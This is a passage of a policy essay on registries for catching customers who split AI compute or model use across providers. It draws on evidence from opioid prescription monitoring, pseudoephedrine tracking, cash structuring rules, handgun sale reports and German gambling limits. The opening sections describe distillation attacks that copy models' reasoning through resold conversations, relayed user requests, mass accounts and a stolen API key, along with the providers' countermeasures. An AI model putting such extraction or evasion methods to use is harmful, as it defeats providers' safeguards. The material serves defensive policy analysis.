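OpenAI has had to keep closing accounts too. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI said in November that it acts each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in copying. Better detection could account for some of these numbers, but losing accounts seems to have raised the operators' costs without deterring them.

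Some copying would leave no account in the copier's name. Anthropic says that developers bought saved conversations from resellers. A registry might list the reseller but not the developer that trained on the data. Anthropic also says that some developers secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers. In that case, a registry might list the relay that forwarded the requests, while the users did not know they were using Claude.

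A company can also limit what an account can extract, regardless of who holds the account. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, which are especially useful for training another model. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, screens requests for attempts to extract it, and bans persistent abusers or caps their usage.

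OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes similar progress. In an internal test, automated attacks recovered protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards 54.0 percent of the time, and from GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards 0.2 percent of the time. Both companies measured their own defenses, and OpenAI's figure comes from a test rather than from real customers. These defenses also don't stop anyone from training on a model's ordinary answers. But if they work as well as the companies report, they can slow copying without identifying everyone involved, which weakens the case for a registry as the main defense against copying.

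A register of training runs would be unlikely to expose copying. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign produced 2,000 tokens, from a model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token. At two FLOP per parameter per token, the answers would have required:

151 × 10^6 × 2,000 × 2 × 400 × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The model size and answer length are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the computing needed to read each request. On these figures, generating the answers would take about a fortieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even if a law counted the computing used to generate synthetic training data, that computing would add little to the copied model's total.

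Successful copying can also make access registration less useful later. The Tribune reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, extracted cyber abilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A US government center judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It is unclear how much of that ability came from copying, but once such a model is available to download, people can use it without appearing in any company's records.

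### Vetting users of dangerous abilities

Small-scale misuse is hard to detect from volume of use, so a company can instead decide who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. Trusted-access programs do this by requiring users to show who they are and why they need access.

Anthropic argues for such programs because its screening software cannot reliably identify a user's purpose. The software is meant to keep information about known biological weapons away from novices. It let through most of the work in two cases of toxin research that could have led to medicines or to new harmful compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on location, not for the research. It concluded that it could safely offer advanced biological abilities only to users it had reason to trust, and noted that other developers had taken similar steps.

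A program of this kind would produce a register of vetted users that lists each person, their institution, their approved purpose and the model abilities the approval covers. The volume of use would matter much less. A university laboratory might need approval for a single sensitive project, while a company handling millions of ordinary customer questions would need none.

A provider can confirm an applicant's identity and still face a difficult decision about whether to grant access. The grant application on smallpox-related viruses described access to high-containment facilities and plans to work with live viruses. A check would probably have confirmed that the laboratory was real and qualified. Whether an American company should help it depends on trust between governments, which identity documents can't establish.

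Special access programs also attract impostors. Anthropic found in February that false accounts most often came through its programs for education, security research and startups, and it tightened the checks on all three. Approval to use a model's dangerous abilities would be worth more to an impostor than a student account, so it would need stronger checks.

An approved customer can also lose control of its account. In another case from September, criminals stole an API key, a code that gives software access to an account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A register would have listed only the legitimate customer. Unusual activity might have revealed the theft, but only if someone was comparing it with the customer's normal work.

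That comparison depends on what data the company keeps. Anthropic's investigations used internet addresses, payment details, technical data about requests and the conversations themselves. Anthropic also reports that state-linked researchers evade its controls in part by abusing zero data retention, under which it does not store a customer's conversations. A trusted-access program could therefore require users of the most sensitive abilities to accept some retention, as Anthropic recommends.

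Goemans and colleagues suggest another use for vetted status. A cloud provider might inspect selected records if software detected dangerous content during an unusual rise in computing, unless the activity matched a verified user's legitimate purpose. A security firm that searches its clients' software for flaws may look much like an attacker, and being registered could spare it repeated inquiries. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will always need enough computing to stand out, and they say much more study is needed on whether such monitoring is legally, technically and commercially feasible.

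### What companies tell one another

AI companies already exchange some information about model copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing "technical indicators" with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

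Such indicators can help a second company recognize an operation that the first has already found. But they aren't a pooled record of customers, and they can't reveal a customer whose use is large only when added up across companies. The NSA, CISA and the FBI have recommended going further by comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Egan and Heim's concern about antitrust law would apply here too.

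Adding up use would not always help, because a user can divide a task among several models so that no provider sees the whole. A customer can spread a DNA order over several suppliers in much the same way. The dating-app operator did this on a large scale, using Claude to write messages for invented people, another company's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and an image model to produce pictures. Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single conversation. It found the connection by investigating the operation, then passed details to the other companies.

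### Three possible records

A registry of access could hold totals of use, a list of approved people or a list of banned ones. Each would detect different things:

| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage registry | A known customer whose use is large only when several companies' figures are combined | Harm from a few requests, or one customer under many names |
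| Register of vetted users | An applicant whom one company refused and another approved | Misuse by an approved person, or use of a stolen account |
| Shared list of banned users | A banned customer who returns with details already on the list | A first offense, or a return with new details |

None of them would cover a downloaded model running on the user's own hardware.

The usage registry is the closest equivalent to a register of computing customers, but it would be weaker because model users can hide their identities more easily. A customer who wants 16,000 chips under a false name needs a plausible company and tens of millions of dollars, while the copying campaigns show that resellers can create model accounts by the thousand. The registry might still help find heavy users who had no reason to hide their names, or check a developer's claim about where its training data came from.

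A register of vetted users works better against splitting than the other two records because companies can refuse anyone who isn't on it. Under the other two, a user can start over with a new name, but here a new name gets no access until somebody approves it. This works only if all the companies offering models with comparable abilities take part. Otherwise, an applicant refused by one company could go to another that vets users less strictly.

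The shared list would be the easiest to start, since companies already ban accounts and exchange warnings. A list of email addresses would go out of date as soon as the operators opened new accounts. Payment methods, technical signs of coordination and the resellers behind the accounts would probably stay useful for longer, although a stolen card or key would identify the victim of the theft.

Sharing bans also makes mistakes more harmful. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic put the false positive rate of its October safeguards at less than 0.1 percent. If that rate applied to customers, a company with 10 million of them could wrongly flag up to 10,000. A shared list could cut a wrongly banned customer off from every leading model instead of just one company's account, so the companies would need to record the reason for each ban and remove the entry from all their systems after a successful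 appeal.

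## Evidence from prescription and medicine-sale registries

US states have kept registries of addictive medicines for decades, partly to stop patients from splitting their purchases. A patient who wants more of a drug than one doctor would prescribe can visit several doctors and fill the prescriptions at different pharmacies, which is called doctor shopping. Each doctor receives one ordinary request, just as each provider in the four-provider example has a customer at half the threshold. Most of the research concerns opioids, which are strong painkillers such as oxycodone.

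In *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, McDonald and Carlson (2013) examined 146.1 million opioid prescriptions that US pharmacies filled in 2008. A data company had linked each patient's prescriptions by matching encrypted names, birth dates and addresses. McDonald and Carlson presumed that 0.7 percent of buyers were doctor shoppers. These buyers averaged 32 prescriptions from ten prescribers and obtained about 4 percent of the opioids sold, adjusted for strength.

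To identify doctor shoppers, McDonald and Carlson used a statistical model that sorted buyers into three groups with different habits, because they found that any fixed cutoff for the number of prescribers would misclassify many patients. In the most extreme group, adults who had paid cash at least once used about 15 prescribers in ten months, while those who always used insurance used about eight. Cash purchases don't appear in insurers' records, so a registry built from those records would have missed many purchases by the heaviest splitters.

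### How a prescription registry works

A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) is a state database of prescriptions for controlled drugs. Pharmacies report each sale, and a doctor or pharmacist can look up a patient's history before prescribing or supplying more. Guth and Zhang (2021), in *Geographic Spillover Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)*, trace the design to a 1939 California program in which pharmacists mailed copies of prescription forms to a central office. Oklahoma started the first fully electronic program in 1990.

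Early prescription drug monitoring programs mainly served the police, and some states prohibited doctors from searching the records. Most states later allowed doctors to search them, but few did. Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, report that fewer than one in ten Florida physicians had created a login by the end of the program's first year. Some states then required doctors to search the records before prescribing certain drugs. When New York did so in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

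### Required and optional checks

Buchmueller and Carey tested whether compulsory searches reduced doctor shopping. They used insurance claims from a random 5 percent of people with drug coverage under Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people. The sample had about 950,000 people in each half-year from 2007 to 2013, and 28 percent of them filled an opioid prescription in a typical half-year.

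During that period, ten states began to require searches, while 17 others started a registry without requiring them. Buchmueller and Carey estimated the effect of each kind of law by comparing states over time:

effect = change in states with the new law − change in other states over the same period

The table shows their main results for people who took opioids. The changes are relative to the average share, so an 8 percent fall from 2.3 percent is about 0.2 percentage points.

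| Outcome in a half-year | Average share of opioid users | Where searches were required | Where searches were optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more prescribers | 2.3 percent | 8 percent fall | No clear change |
| Five or more pharmacies | 0.6 percent | 16 percent fall | About a 17 percent rise |
| Overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | 9 percent | 6 percent fall | No clear change |
| A very high average daily dose | 1.7 percent | No change | No clear change |
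| An opioid poisoning | 0.2 percent | No clear change | No clear change |

The rise in pharmacy use under optional searches is probably not a real effect of the law. Buchmueller and Carey tested ten outcomes, so one misleading result is quite likely. They conclude that optional registries did not work. The published version, Buchmueller and Carey (2018), also concludes that optional searches had no effect and that compulsory searches reduced misuse.

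Patients may have stopped trying to split their prescriptions, or they may have tried as often and met more refusals. Buchmueller and Carey could distinguish the two by counting new-patient visits, which doctors bill to Medicare differently whether or not they prescribe anything. The share of opioid users with four or more such visits in a half-year fell by 14 percent where searches were compulsory. Many of these visits have innocent explanations, but the fall suggests that some people stopped looking for new doctors.

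The effects were larger among about 42,000 people who had used five or more prescribers in an earlier six-month period. In this group, use of five or more pharmacies fell by a quarter and frequent new-patient visits fell by 37 percent. The laws had no detectable effect on prescriptions for antidepressants or statins (cholesterol medicines), which makes a general change in medical care a less likely explanation.

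The result for multiple prescribers comes from only eight of the ten states because the data did not identify prescribers in 2007, according to the study's online appendix. Medicare patients are also older or more often disabled than most people who misuse opioids. Still, dropping any one state from the analysis made little difference.

### Do checks have to be compulsory?

Later studies have mostly supported compulsory searches. Grecu, Dave and Saffer (2019), in *Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse*, used admissions for addiction treatment and deaths related to prescription drugs instead of insurance claims. They found that opening a registry had no substantial effect, but that prescription drug abuse was lower where states required searches, especially among people aged 18 to 24. Neumark and Savych, in *Effects of Opioid-Related Policies on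 Opioid Utilization, Nature of Medical Care*, found that compulsory searches helped reduce opioid use among injured workers.

Guth and Zhang argue that registries can work without compulsory searches. They studied shipments of oxycodone to pharmacies from 2006 to 2014 and found that sales fell by about 5.6 percent of the 2006 national average once doctors could search a registry electronically, even where the law didn't require it. States' programs have several possible start dates, and they chose a set partly because earlier research had linked it most closely to falling opioid sales, which may have favored this result. A fall in total sales is also weak evidence of less splitting, because sales would fall too if doctors became more cautious with every patient.

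An Australian study is harder to reconcile with Buchmueller and Carey's. The state of Victoria opened its registry in April 2019 and made searches compulsory a year later. In *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation on Rates and Characteristics*, Picco, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed patients at 562 general practices and counted those who obtained monitored medicines from four or more prescribers within 90 days. For comparison, they counted patients who did the same with psychiatric and other medicines that the registry didn't cover.

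When the optional registry opened, the rate for monitored medicines immediately dropped by 3.55 people per 1,000 relative to the comparison group, which put it 15.4 percent below the predicted rate. The rate did not drop further when searches became compulsory, and the gap between the two groups then began to widen again. Because the compulsory rule coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted visits to doctors, the study is a weak test of that rule and better evidence that an optional registry can work.

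The software may explain the difference from the United States. In Victoria, the registry commonly connects to the program doctors use to write prescriptions, and a colored warning appears when a patient has seen four or more prescribers. In Florida, doctors had to create a login before they could use the registry. Australian doctors may have checked the records without being legally required to because it took almost no effort.

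Picco and colleagues also found that 96 percent of multiple-prescriber episodes took place within a single clinic. Many of these patients had probably seen whichever doctor was free, so a fall in the number of these episodes doesn't necessarily mean less evasion. More broadly, Schneberk, Raffetto and colleagues (2020), in *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop*, judged that there was still too little evidence to say whether PDMPs curb doctor shopping.

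More frequent reporting doesn't seem to help unless doctors look at the reports. Twenty of the states without compulsory searches made pharmacies report more often, for example daily instead of weekly, and Buchmueller and Carey found no clear effect on misuse. They also found that laws requiring a search for every patient tended to reduce excessive quantities more than laws requiring one only when the doctor was suspicious, but even the narrower laws reduced doctor shopping.

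### Across the state line

A patient could also avoid a state's registry by getting prescriptions in another state. Guth and Zhang cite a finding that in 2014 only 23 states had any agreement to share PDMP data, and many of those agreements were one-way. Only Michigan and Indiana shared data with all their neighbors.

Many people live near a state border or spend winters in another state, so getting a prescription out of state isn't evidence of evasion. Buchmueller and Carey therefore compared the share of each patient's opioid prescriptions that came from out-of-state prescribers with the share for the patient's other medicines. In states that made registry searches compulsory, the difference between the two shares grew by about a third of a standard deviation. This suggests some displacement to other states, but the evidence is weak because the result was significant only at the 10 percent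 level.

Guth and Zhang found the same pattern in pharmacy sales. When a state gave doctors electronic access to its registry, opioid sales and overdose deaths rose slightly in counties just across the border. Counties on a state line normally sold more opioids than similar counties in the interior, but the gap narrowed when both states had electronic registries. Both results would be expected if some buyers were traveling to the state with weaker checks. Guth and Zhang recommend a national registry.

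Use can also shift to a different product. Picco and colleagues report that after Victoria's registry opened, doctors started more patients on medicines it did not cover, including the painkiller tramadol. The state added tramadol to the registry in July 2023.

### Deaths and the shift to heroin

Doctor shopping and overdose are closely related. Half the people in Buchmueller and Carey's sample who ever had an opioid poisoning had used five or more prescribers in some half-year, compared with 18 percent of everyone else. Yet they found no statistically significant fall in poisonings where searching the registry was compulsory, even among former doctor shoppers. Poisonings are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest fall, but it is not good evidence that a registry reduces deaths in proportion to the fall in splitting.

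This is partly because doctor shopping accounts for a limited share of the harm. *Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids*, a study from Quebec, found that doctor shoppers were about five times as likely as other patients to overdose, though this estimate is imprecise because the sample included few overdoses. Most overdoses involved no doctor shopping, so a registry that ended the practice would not have prevented them.

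Studies of deaths across the whole population have conflicting results. Buchmueller and Carey cite a 2014 review of 14 studies that found no clear effect of PDMPs on total prescribing or health, and two 2016 papers that linked stronger programs to fewer overdose deaths. Guth and Zhang also found fewer deaths after states introduced electronic access, a fall equal to 12.3 percent of the 2006 national rate.

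That figure covers deaths from prescription opioids such as oxycodone. Heroin has a separate code in US death records, so if a registry led someone to switch from pills to heroin and that person died, Guth and Zhang's count would improve. Buchmueller and Carey also left heroin out of their definition of poisoning, because their sample had too few heroin cases to study. Neither result shows whether registries saved lives overall.

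Several researchers argue that some people did switch. Guth and Zhang cite two 2021 papers that attribute a rise in heroin deaths to restrictions under PDMPs, and *Opioid deprescribing*, a 2025 review, reports a similar link. Switching is a plausible explanation because opioid dependence doesn't end when a doctor refuses a prescription.

The cause is hard to isolate, though. In 2010, the maker of OxyContin, a widely misused brand of oxycodone, changed the pill's formula. Guth and Zhang found in earlier work that heroin misuse rose as OxyContin sales fell. Many states were strengthening their registries in the same years. Comparing states helps separate the two causes, but only if the new formula didn't have a larger effect in the states that were tightening their rules. The evidence that registries reduce patients' use of many prescribers is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence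 that they reduce deaths or cause a shift to heroin.

### Tracking a cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a common decongestant and the main ingredient in methamphetamine made in small illegal laboratories. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes attempts to control its sale. Police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, a count that includes abandoned equipment and chemicals as well as working laboratories. States began to require photo identification from buyers, and a federal law passed in 2006 set daily and monthly limits on what each customer could buy. Sellers had to keep the medicine behind the counter and record every sale in a logbook.

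A paper logbook could enforce the limit at one store but not across several. Many states therefore adopted the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which electronically connects pharmacies in all participating states. Before completing a sale, the pharmacy enters the customer's identification, and the system adds up that person's earlier purchases. If the new purchase would put the total over the limit, the clerk gets an alert to stop the sale. In 2011, the system blocked about 435,000 attempts in 11 states, compared with 15.5 million purchases. Some of those blocks were for other reasons, such as the buyer's age.

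This system is almost exactly the central registry that proposals for computing describe, since it covers many sellers, works in real time, crosses state lines and requires a check before every sale. But GAO found that it had not reduced laboratory incidents, because producers got around it by recruiting groups of people, including students and homeless people, who each bought a legal amount. Other buyers used false identification. In one Tennessee case, at least eight people used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the system blocked only one of their purchases.

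NPLEx also made some investigations harder. Police in Indiana and Tennessee had previously used databases that recorded sales over the limit without stopping them. An illegal purchase gave them a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. Once NPLEx began to block these purchases, fewer buyers broke the limit, and the police had to find another way to identify suspects. Police in other states still found the records useful for building a case after finding a laboratory.

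### Tracking compared with prescriptions

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. The next table compares them with the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest. The Oregon and Mississippi counts for the first year are GAO data reported in Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?*.

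| State | Policy | Laboratory incidents in the year it began | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Tracking from 2006 | 223 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | Tracking from 2006 | 903 | 2,326 |
| Kentucky | Tracking from June 2008 | 442 | 1,758 |
| Oregon | Prescription from July 2006 | 67 | 11 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from July 2010 | 937 | 321 |

The table may greatly overstate how effective prescription rules were. Oregon's count had already fallen from 632 in 2004 to 232 in 2005, before the prescription rule. From 2005 to 2011 it fell by 95 percent, but Washington State's fell by 94 percent without such a rule. GAO used a statistical model to try to account for regional trends and other differences, and still found that Oregon's rule was associated with a fall of more than 90 percent in the rate of incidents. Two studies from 2012 had found otherwise. GAO attributed the disagreement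 to differences in methods and in when the researchers extracted the data.

Incidents also fell by more than half in Mississippi's neighbors Arkansas and Louisiana between 2009 and 2011. One possible reason is that federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of 2011, which gave police less incentive to report laboratories. That can't be the whole explanation, because reports from Tennessee, another neighbor, rose by 56 percent over the same two years. The evidence that tracking failed to stop organized groups of buyers is therefore more convincing than the evidence on how well prescription requirements worked.

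Buyers also crossed state lines. NPLEx recorded more than 172,000 purchases in neighboring states by people with Mississippi identification, though some of these buyers surely had colds. Arkansas responded by requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine from most people without Arkansas identification. Alabama required a prescription from customers whose home state required one, so Mississippi residents needed one there too.

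Even in Oregon, methamphetamine remained widely available. Mexican trafficking organizations were bringing in the finished drug and, by a federal estimate, supplied about 80 percent of US consumption. Closing small laboratories reduced fires, contamination and danger to children, but had little effect on the drug's supply.

### The cost to ordinary buyers

Manufacturers preferred tracking and paid for NPLEx. According to Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013), a study backed by their trade association predicted that prescription rules would cut use of the medicine by 83 percent and lead about 60 million people not to seek treatment for colds or allergies. It also estimated that states would lose $219.2 million in tax revenue over ten years. Supporters of prescription rules replied that the costs of methamphetamine were higher.

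The manufacturers had an interest in a high estimate, but the drop in Mississippi's sales was close to it. Pharmacies there sold or dispensed about 749,000 packages in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a fall of 74 percent. Sales of the main substitute did not rise. GAO couldn't tell how much of the fall came from people going without treatment and how much from the loss of illegal buyers.

Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015) still described the two states as the only ones that required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. The Tan Sheet's *State Officials Urging Rx Pseudoephedrine Face Strong Lobby* links to a report that former Mississippi governor Haley Barbour had encouraged the industry to seek repeal in that state on the ground that tracking cost consumers less. Both states later dropped the requirement, effective January 2022.

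### Using these lessons for computing

The prescription studies suggest that a computing registry should require providers to check it as well as report to it. A provider would have to look up a customer's total use before starting a large job, as a New York doctor must look up a patient. The burden would be small. If 2,000 large customers each placed one order a week, providers would make about 104,000 searches a year, fewer than New York's doctors make in three days. Victoria's experience suggests building the search into the software providers already use to take orders.

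Prompt reporting matters more for computing than for medicine. A doctor who sees last week's prescriptions can still refuse the next one, but a quarterly report might arrive after a 90-day training run has finished. Providers would need to record large orders in the registry when customers place them. Other providers would also have to check the entries, since faster reporting alone had no measurable effect in the states.

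Alabama's law suggests a partial solution to evasion across borders. A country could require its providers to apply the registration rules of a customer's home country, without waiting for a worldwide registry. But a company can set up a foreign subsidiary more easily than a person can get another state's driving license, so the rule would have to depend on who owns the customer, as the November 2026 export rule does.

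Experience with NPLEx, the pseudoephedrine sales registry, suggests that buyers can evade a register by splitting purchases when extra identities are easy to obtain. GAO reported that a box of pseudoephedrine costing $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100, enough of a markup to pay many people to make small purchases. A false identity is much harder to create for a large computing customer than for a model user, so a register of computing customers should resist this tactic better than NPLEx did, but a register of model accounts might do no better.

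Providers also have a stronger financial incentive than doctors to accept suspicious customers. A doctor who turns away a patient loses the fee for a visit, while a provider that turns away one share of the example run loses $35 million. Some providers might search the registry as the law requires but accept a weak explanation for what they find. However, an authority could review every order that took a customer's total over the threshold because there are so few large customers, while no state could do this for millions of patients.

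The small number of computing customers makes a registry's effect much harder to measure. Buchmueller and Carey could detect an 8 percent fall because about 6,000 people in their sample used five or more prescribers in a typical half-year. If the number of computing customers splitting their use fell from two in 2,000 one year to one the next, nobody could tell whether the registry caused the drop. An authority would have to test the system directly, for instance by arranging split orders of its own and counting how many the providers caught.

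An 8 percent fall in doctor shopping is also useful because each patient who stops is a separate gain. But a computing registry may exist to catch a single dangerous run, and deterring some of the less determined developers would not make up for missing it.

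## Evidence from cash, firearms, gambling and DNA orders

The term "structuring" comes from US banking, where regulators have dealt with split transactions for decades. Banks have had to report large cash transactions to the Treasury since 1972, and the threshold has always been $10,000. Casinos and money-transfer businesses file the same reports.

According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Treasury responded to splitting in 1987 by requiring each institution to add up related cash transactions over a business day and report them if the total exceeded $10,000. A bank has to combine cash from all its branches and machines, and count it toward the totals of both the person who hands it over and the person or business that owns it. A customer who splits $18,000 evenly between two branches of one bank on the same day therefore triggers a report, but if the customer splits it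 between two banks or two days, no bank has a daily total above $10,000.

To add up a person's transactions, a bank needs information about amounts well below the threshold, because it can't know in the morning whether the same person will return in the afternoon. The banks that GAO interviewed interpreted the rules differently. Some recorded who made every cash transaction, one started at $500, and three large banks did not record this below $10,000. A compute registry with vague rules could have the same problem, because a provider that records only jobs over the threshold has no record of the smaller jobs that need to be added up.

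### The offense of splitting

Two other rules address customers who split cash between banks. Breaking up transactions to avoid a report is a federal offense, and banks must file a suspicious activity report when a customer's transactions look designed to stay below the threshold. FinCEN keeps both kinds of report in a database that investigators can search by name. An investigator can therefore find reports on the same customer from two banks, even if neither bank knew about the other.

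Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the $10,000 rule and change their behavior to avoid it. Many of the officials saw this as an advantage, because avoiding a currency transaction report often leads a bank to file a suspicious activity report. The evidence for this comes from these interviews, which don't show how many criminals stopped using banks or split their cash undetected.

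This approach would work less well for computing. Repeated deposits just under $10,000 look suspicious because people rarely have another reason to choose those amounts. In the four-provider example, each provider sees only one order at half the threshold, which is no reason for suspicion. A provider would need other signs, such as a customer reducing an order after learning that a larger one would require identity checks.

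Making it a crime to split a training run across providers would add little to a law that counts the model's total compute, because that law already covers split runs. It would matter more if the threshold applied to each provider separately, but prosecutors would have to prove that the developer split the run to avoid registration, and the developer could answer that no provider had 64,000 chips to spare.

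The banking offense has also harmed people who were not hiding anything. It applies to lawful money, and a shop might deposit $9,000 at a time because its insurance covers no more cash than that on the premises. US tax investigators seized money from small businesses because of such deposits, sometimes without charging anyone. In 2019, Congress limited these seizures to money from an illegal source and money split up to hide another crime. A computing law could include a similar safeguard by penalizing splitting only when a developer has also concealed a run that it had to register.

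FinCEN's 314(a) program may be a better model for computing. It lets law enforcement agencies ask financial institutions across the country whether they have accounts or transactions for a person who may be involved in terrorism or money laundering. A computing authority could send a similar request to all compute providers after one of them raised a concern. If the developer in the example had used its real name, a single request would reveal the full 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This would require much less routine reporting than a central registry, but it depends on somebody becoming suspicious first.

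### 167 million reports

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal during that period, most of them only once. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. In 2023, agencies opened less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports through the two routes combined.

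These figures are a rough guide to how useful the reports are. The portal records investigators who download 5,000 reports without reading any, but not those who read only the summary on the results page. A report can also be useful long after a bank files it. By the end of 2023, agencies had opened 7.6 percent of the reports from 2014.

In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access, an estimated 96 percent had used the cash reports in the previous three years and 91 percent considered them important. Agencies mostly look up people they are already investigating. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators began an average of about 35 cases a year from the reports between 2020 and 2022. Institutions were filing roughly 18 million reports a year, or about 500,000 for each new case. Other agencies probably also began cases from the reports, but few of them track results.

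An estimated 90 percent of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports about matters other than structuring instead of the reports, and 64 percent said they could have done so about as efficiently. This suggests that reports based on a bank's suspicion provide much of what agencies need, although banks might file fewer of them if criminals had no threshold to avoid.

The number of reports is large partly because the threshold has not kept up with inflation. In 2023 dollars, $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880. GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. An earlier GAO report cites a FinCEN estimate that doubling the reporting thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65 percent in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21 percent. Law enforcement agencies generally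 opposed an increase because they expected to lose useful information.

A computing registry could avoid the backlog if it stayed small. If 2,000 large customers each generated one report a month, the authority would receive 24,000 a year. An official reviewing 20 a day for 220 days would read 4,400, so six officials could read them all. With 100,000 customers, the same work would take more than 270 officials, and the authority would probably search the reports only for names it already knew, which would do little to catch a developer nobody suspected.

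Exemptions have not solved the problem for banks. A bank may exempt certain regular business customers from cash reports, but staff at large and regional banks told GAO that exemptions took more time and money, and carried more legal risk, than filing the reports. Smaller banks found that many of their customers did not qualify. If a computing authority wants providers to stop reporting harmless customers, it must make exempting a customer easier than continuing to report it.

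Banks can also combine too many transactions in one report. One large bank had cash reports that named more than 750 people and businesses. Officials at two federal bodies said such reports may combine unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to trace. Agencies opened 52 percent of the reports with more than 50 names in 2023, compared with 2.3 percent of all reports, but GAO warns that this is perhaps only because a long list of names matches more searches. A computing registry should therefore keep each provider's entry alongside the combined total, so that an investigator can break the total down by provider.

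### Handguns counted by dealer

Licensed gun dealers in the United States must report to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) when they sell two or more pistols or revolvers to the same unlicensed person at one time or within any five consecutive business days. They must send the report by the end of the day on which the multiple sale occurs, with a copy to the state or local police.

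The rule adds up a buyer's purchases over several days, but not across dealers. Four dealers can each sell one handgun to the same person in the same week without filing a report, even though a single dealer would have to report selling that person two. Federal law also doesn't require records of gun transfers between private individuals.

Investigators can use the reports after a crime. According to ATF, a gun that police recover from a crime may point to trafficking if it was part of a multiple purchase, and ATF also looks at how soon after the sale police recovered it. Investigators can make these checks because the gun's serial number leads back to the dealer. A finished AI model has no such mark identifying the chips that trained it, so an authority that found a dangerous model could not trace it to the right provider's records. The records would have to be searchable by customer or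 date.

The five-day period is better designed than the one-day period for cash because it can begin on any day. Suppose a computing registry had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and added up each customer's use by calendar quarter. A 90-day run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP that began halfway through a quarter would appear as 8 × 10^25 FLOP in each of two quarters, so the customer would not have to register. A registry that added up use over any 90 consecutive days would find the full amount. A longer period would also cover slower runs, but it would add more of a customer's unrelated work to the total.

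Some states have gone further and limited buyers to one handgun a month. Such a limit has to count a buyer's purchases from all dealers, or each dealer could sell the same person a gun in the same month. After Virginia introduced a limit in 1993, guns that police recovered in northeastern states were less likely to have come from Virginia dealers. This is good evidence that bulk buyers had been using those dealers, but the buyers may have switched to dealers in states without a limit. Developers could similarly avoid a national computing registry by moving their runs abroad.

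### One deposit limit for every gambling site

Germany's limit on online gambling deposits is the closest existing equivalent to a compute threshold that applies across providers. The states' gambling treaty (Gesetze Bayern, *GlüStV 2021*) requires online gambling companies to ask each new player to set a monthly deposit limit. The limit applies to the player's combined deposits at all licensed companies and normally can't exceed €1,000.

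A central computer system called LUGAS enforces the limit using two files, according to the German states' interim evaluation of the treaty (Länder, 2024). The limit file holds each player's limit and monitors whether the player's combined deposits stay within it. The activity file shows whether a player is already active at another company. A company must check this file before letting anyone play, because the treaty bans gambling at two sites at once and requires a five-minute break when a player switches companies.

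A computing registry could use both ideas. A limit file would keep a running total of a customer's use, and an activity file would help detect parallel splitting by showing immediately that a customer had large jobs at several providers. Developers have good reasons to use several providers, so the authority would want to know about the overlap without banning it.

#### Two years to connect everyone

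The central files were ready when the treaty took effect in July 2021, but many companies were not. Suppliers of lottery software received the technical specifications only shortly before the start, and the last state lottery companies connected in mid-2022. Sports betting companies objected on data protection grounds and challenged the requirement in court. They connected between July and December 2022, after the authorities set a deadline and warned that they would reconsider whether the companies were fit to hold a license. Most did not begin sending data on raised limits until May 2023, after the states' joint gambling authority, the GGL, intervened.

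Until then, a player could reach the limit at the connected companies and keep depositing at the others. In the four-provider example, a registry that only two providers had joined would show exactly 10^26 FLOP, which is not above the threshold. Slot and poker companies caused no such delay, because they had to connect before they could operate under their new licenses. A computing law could likewise require providers to connect before selling large amounts of computing, instead of expecting existing providers to join later.

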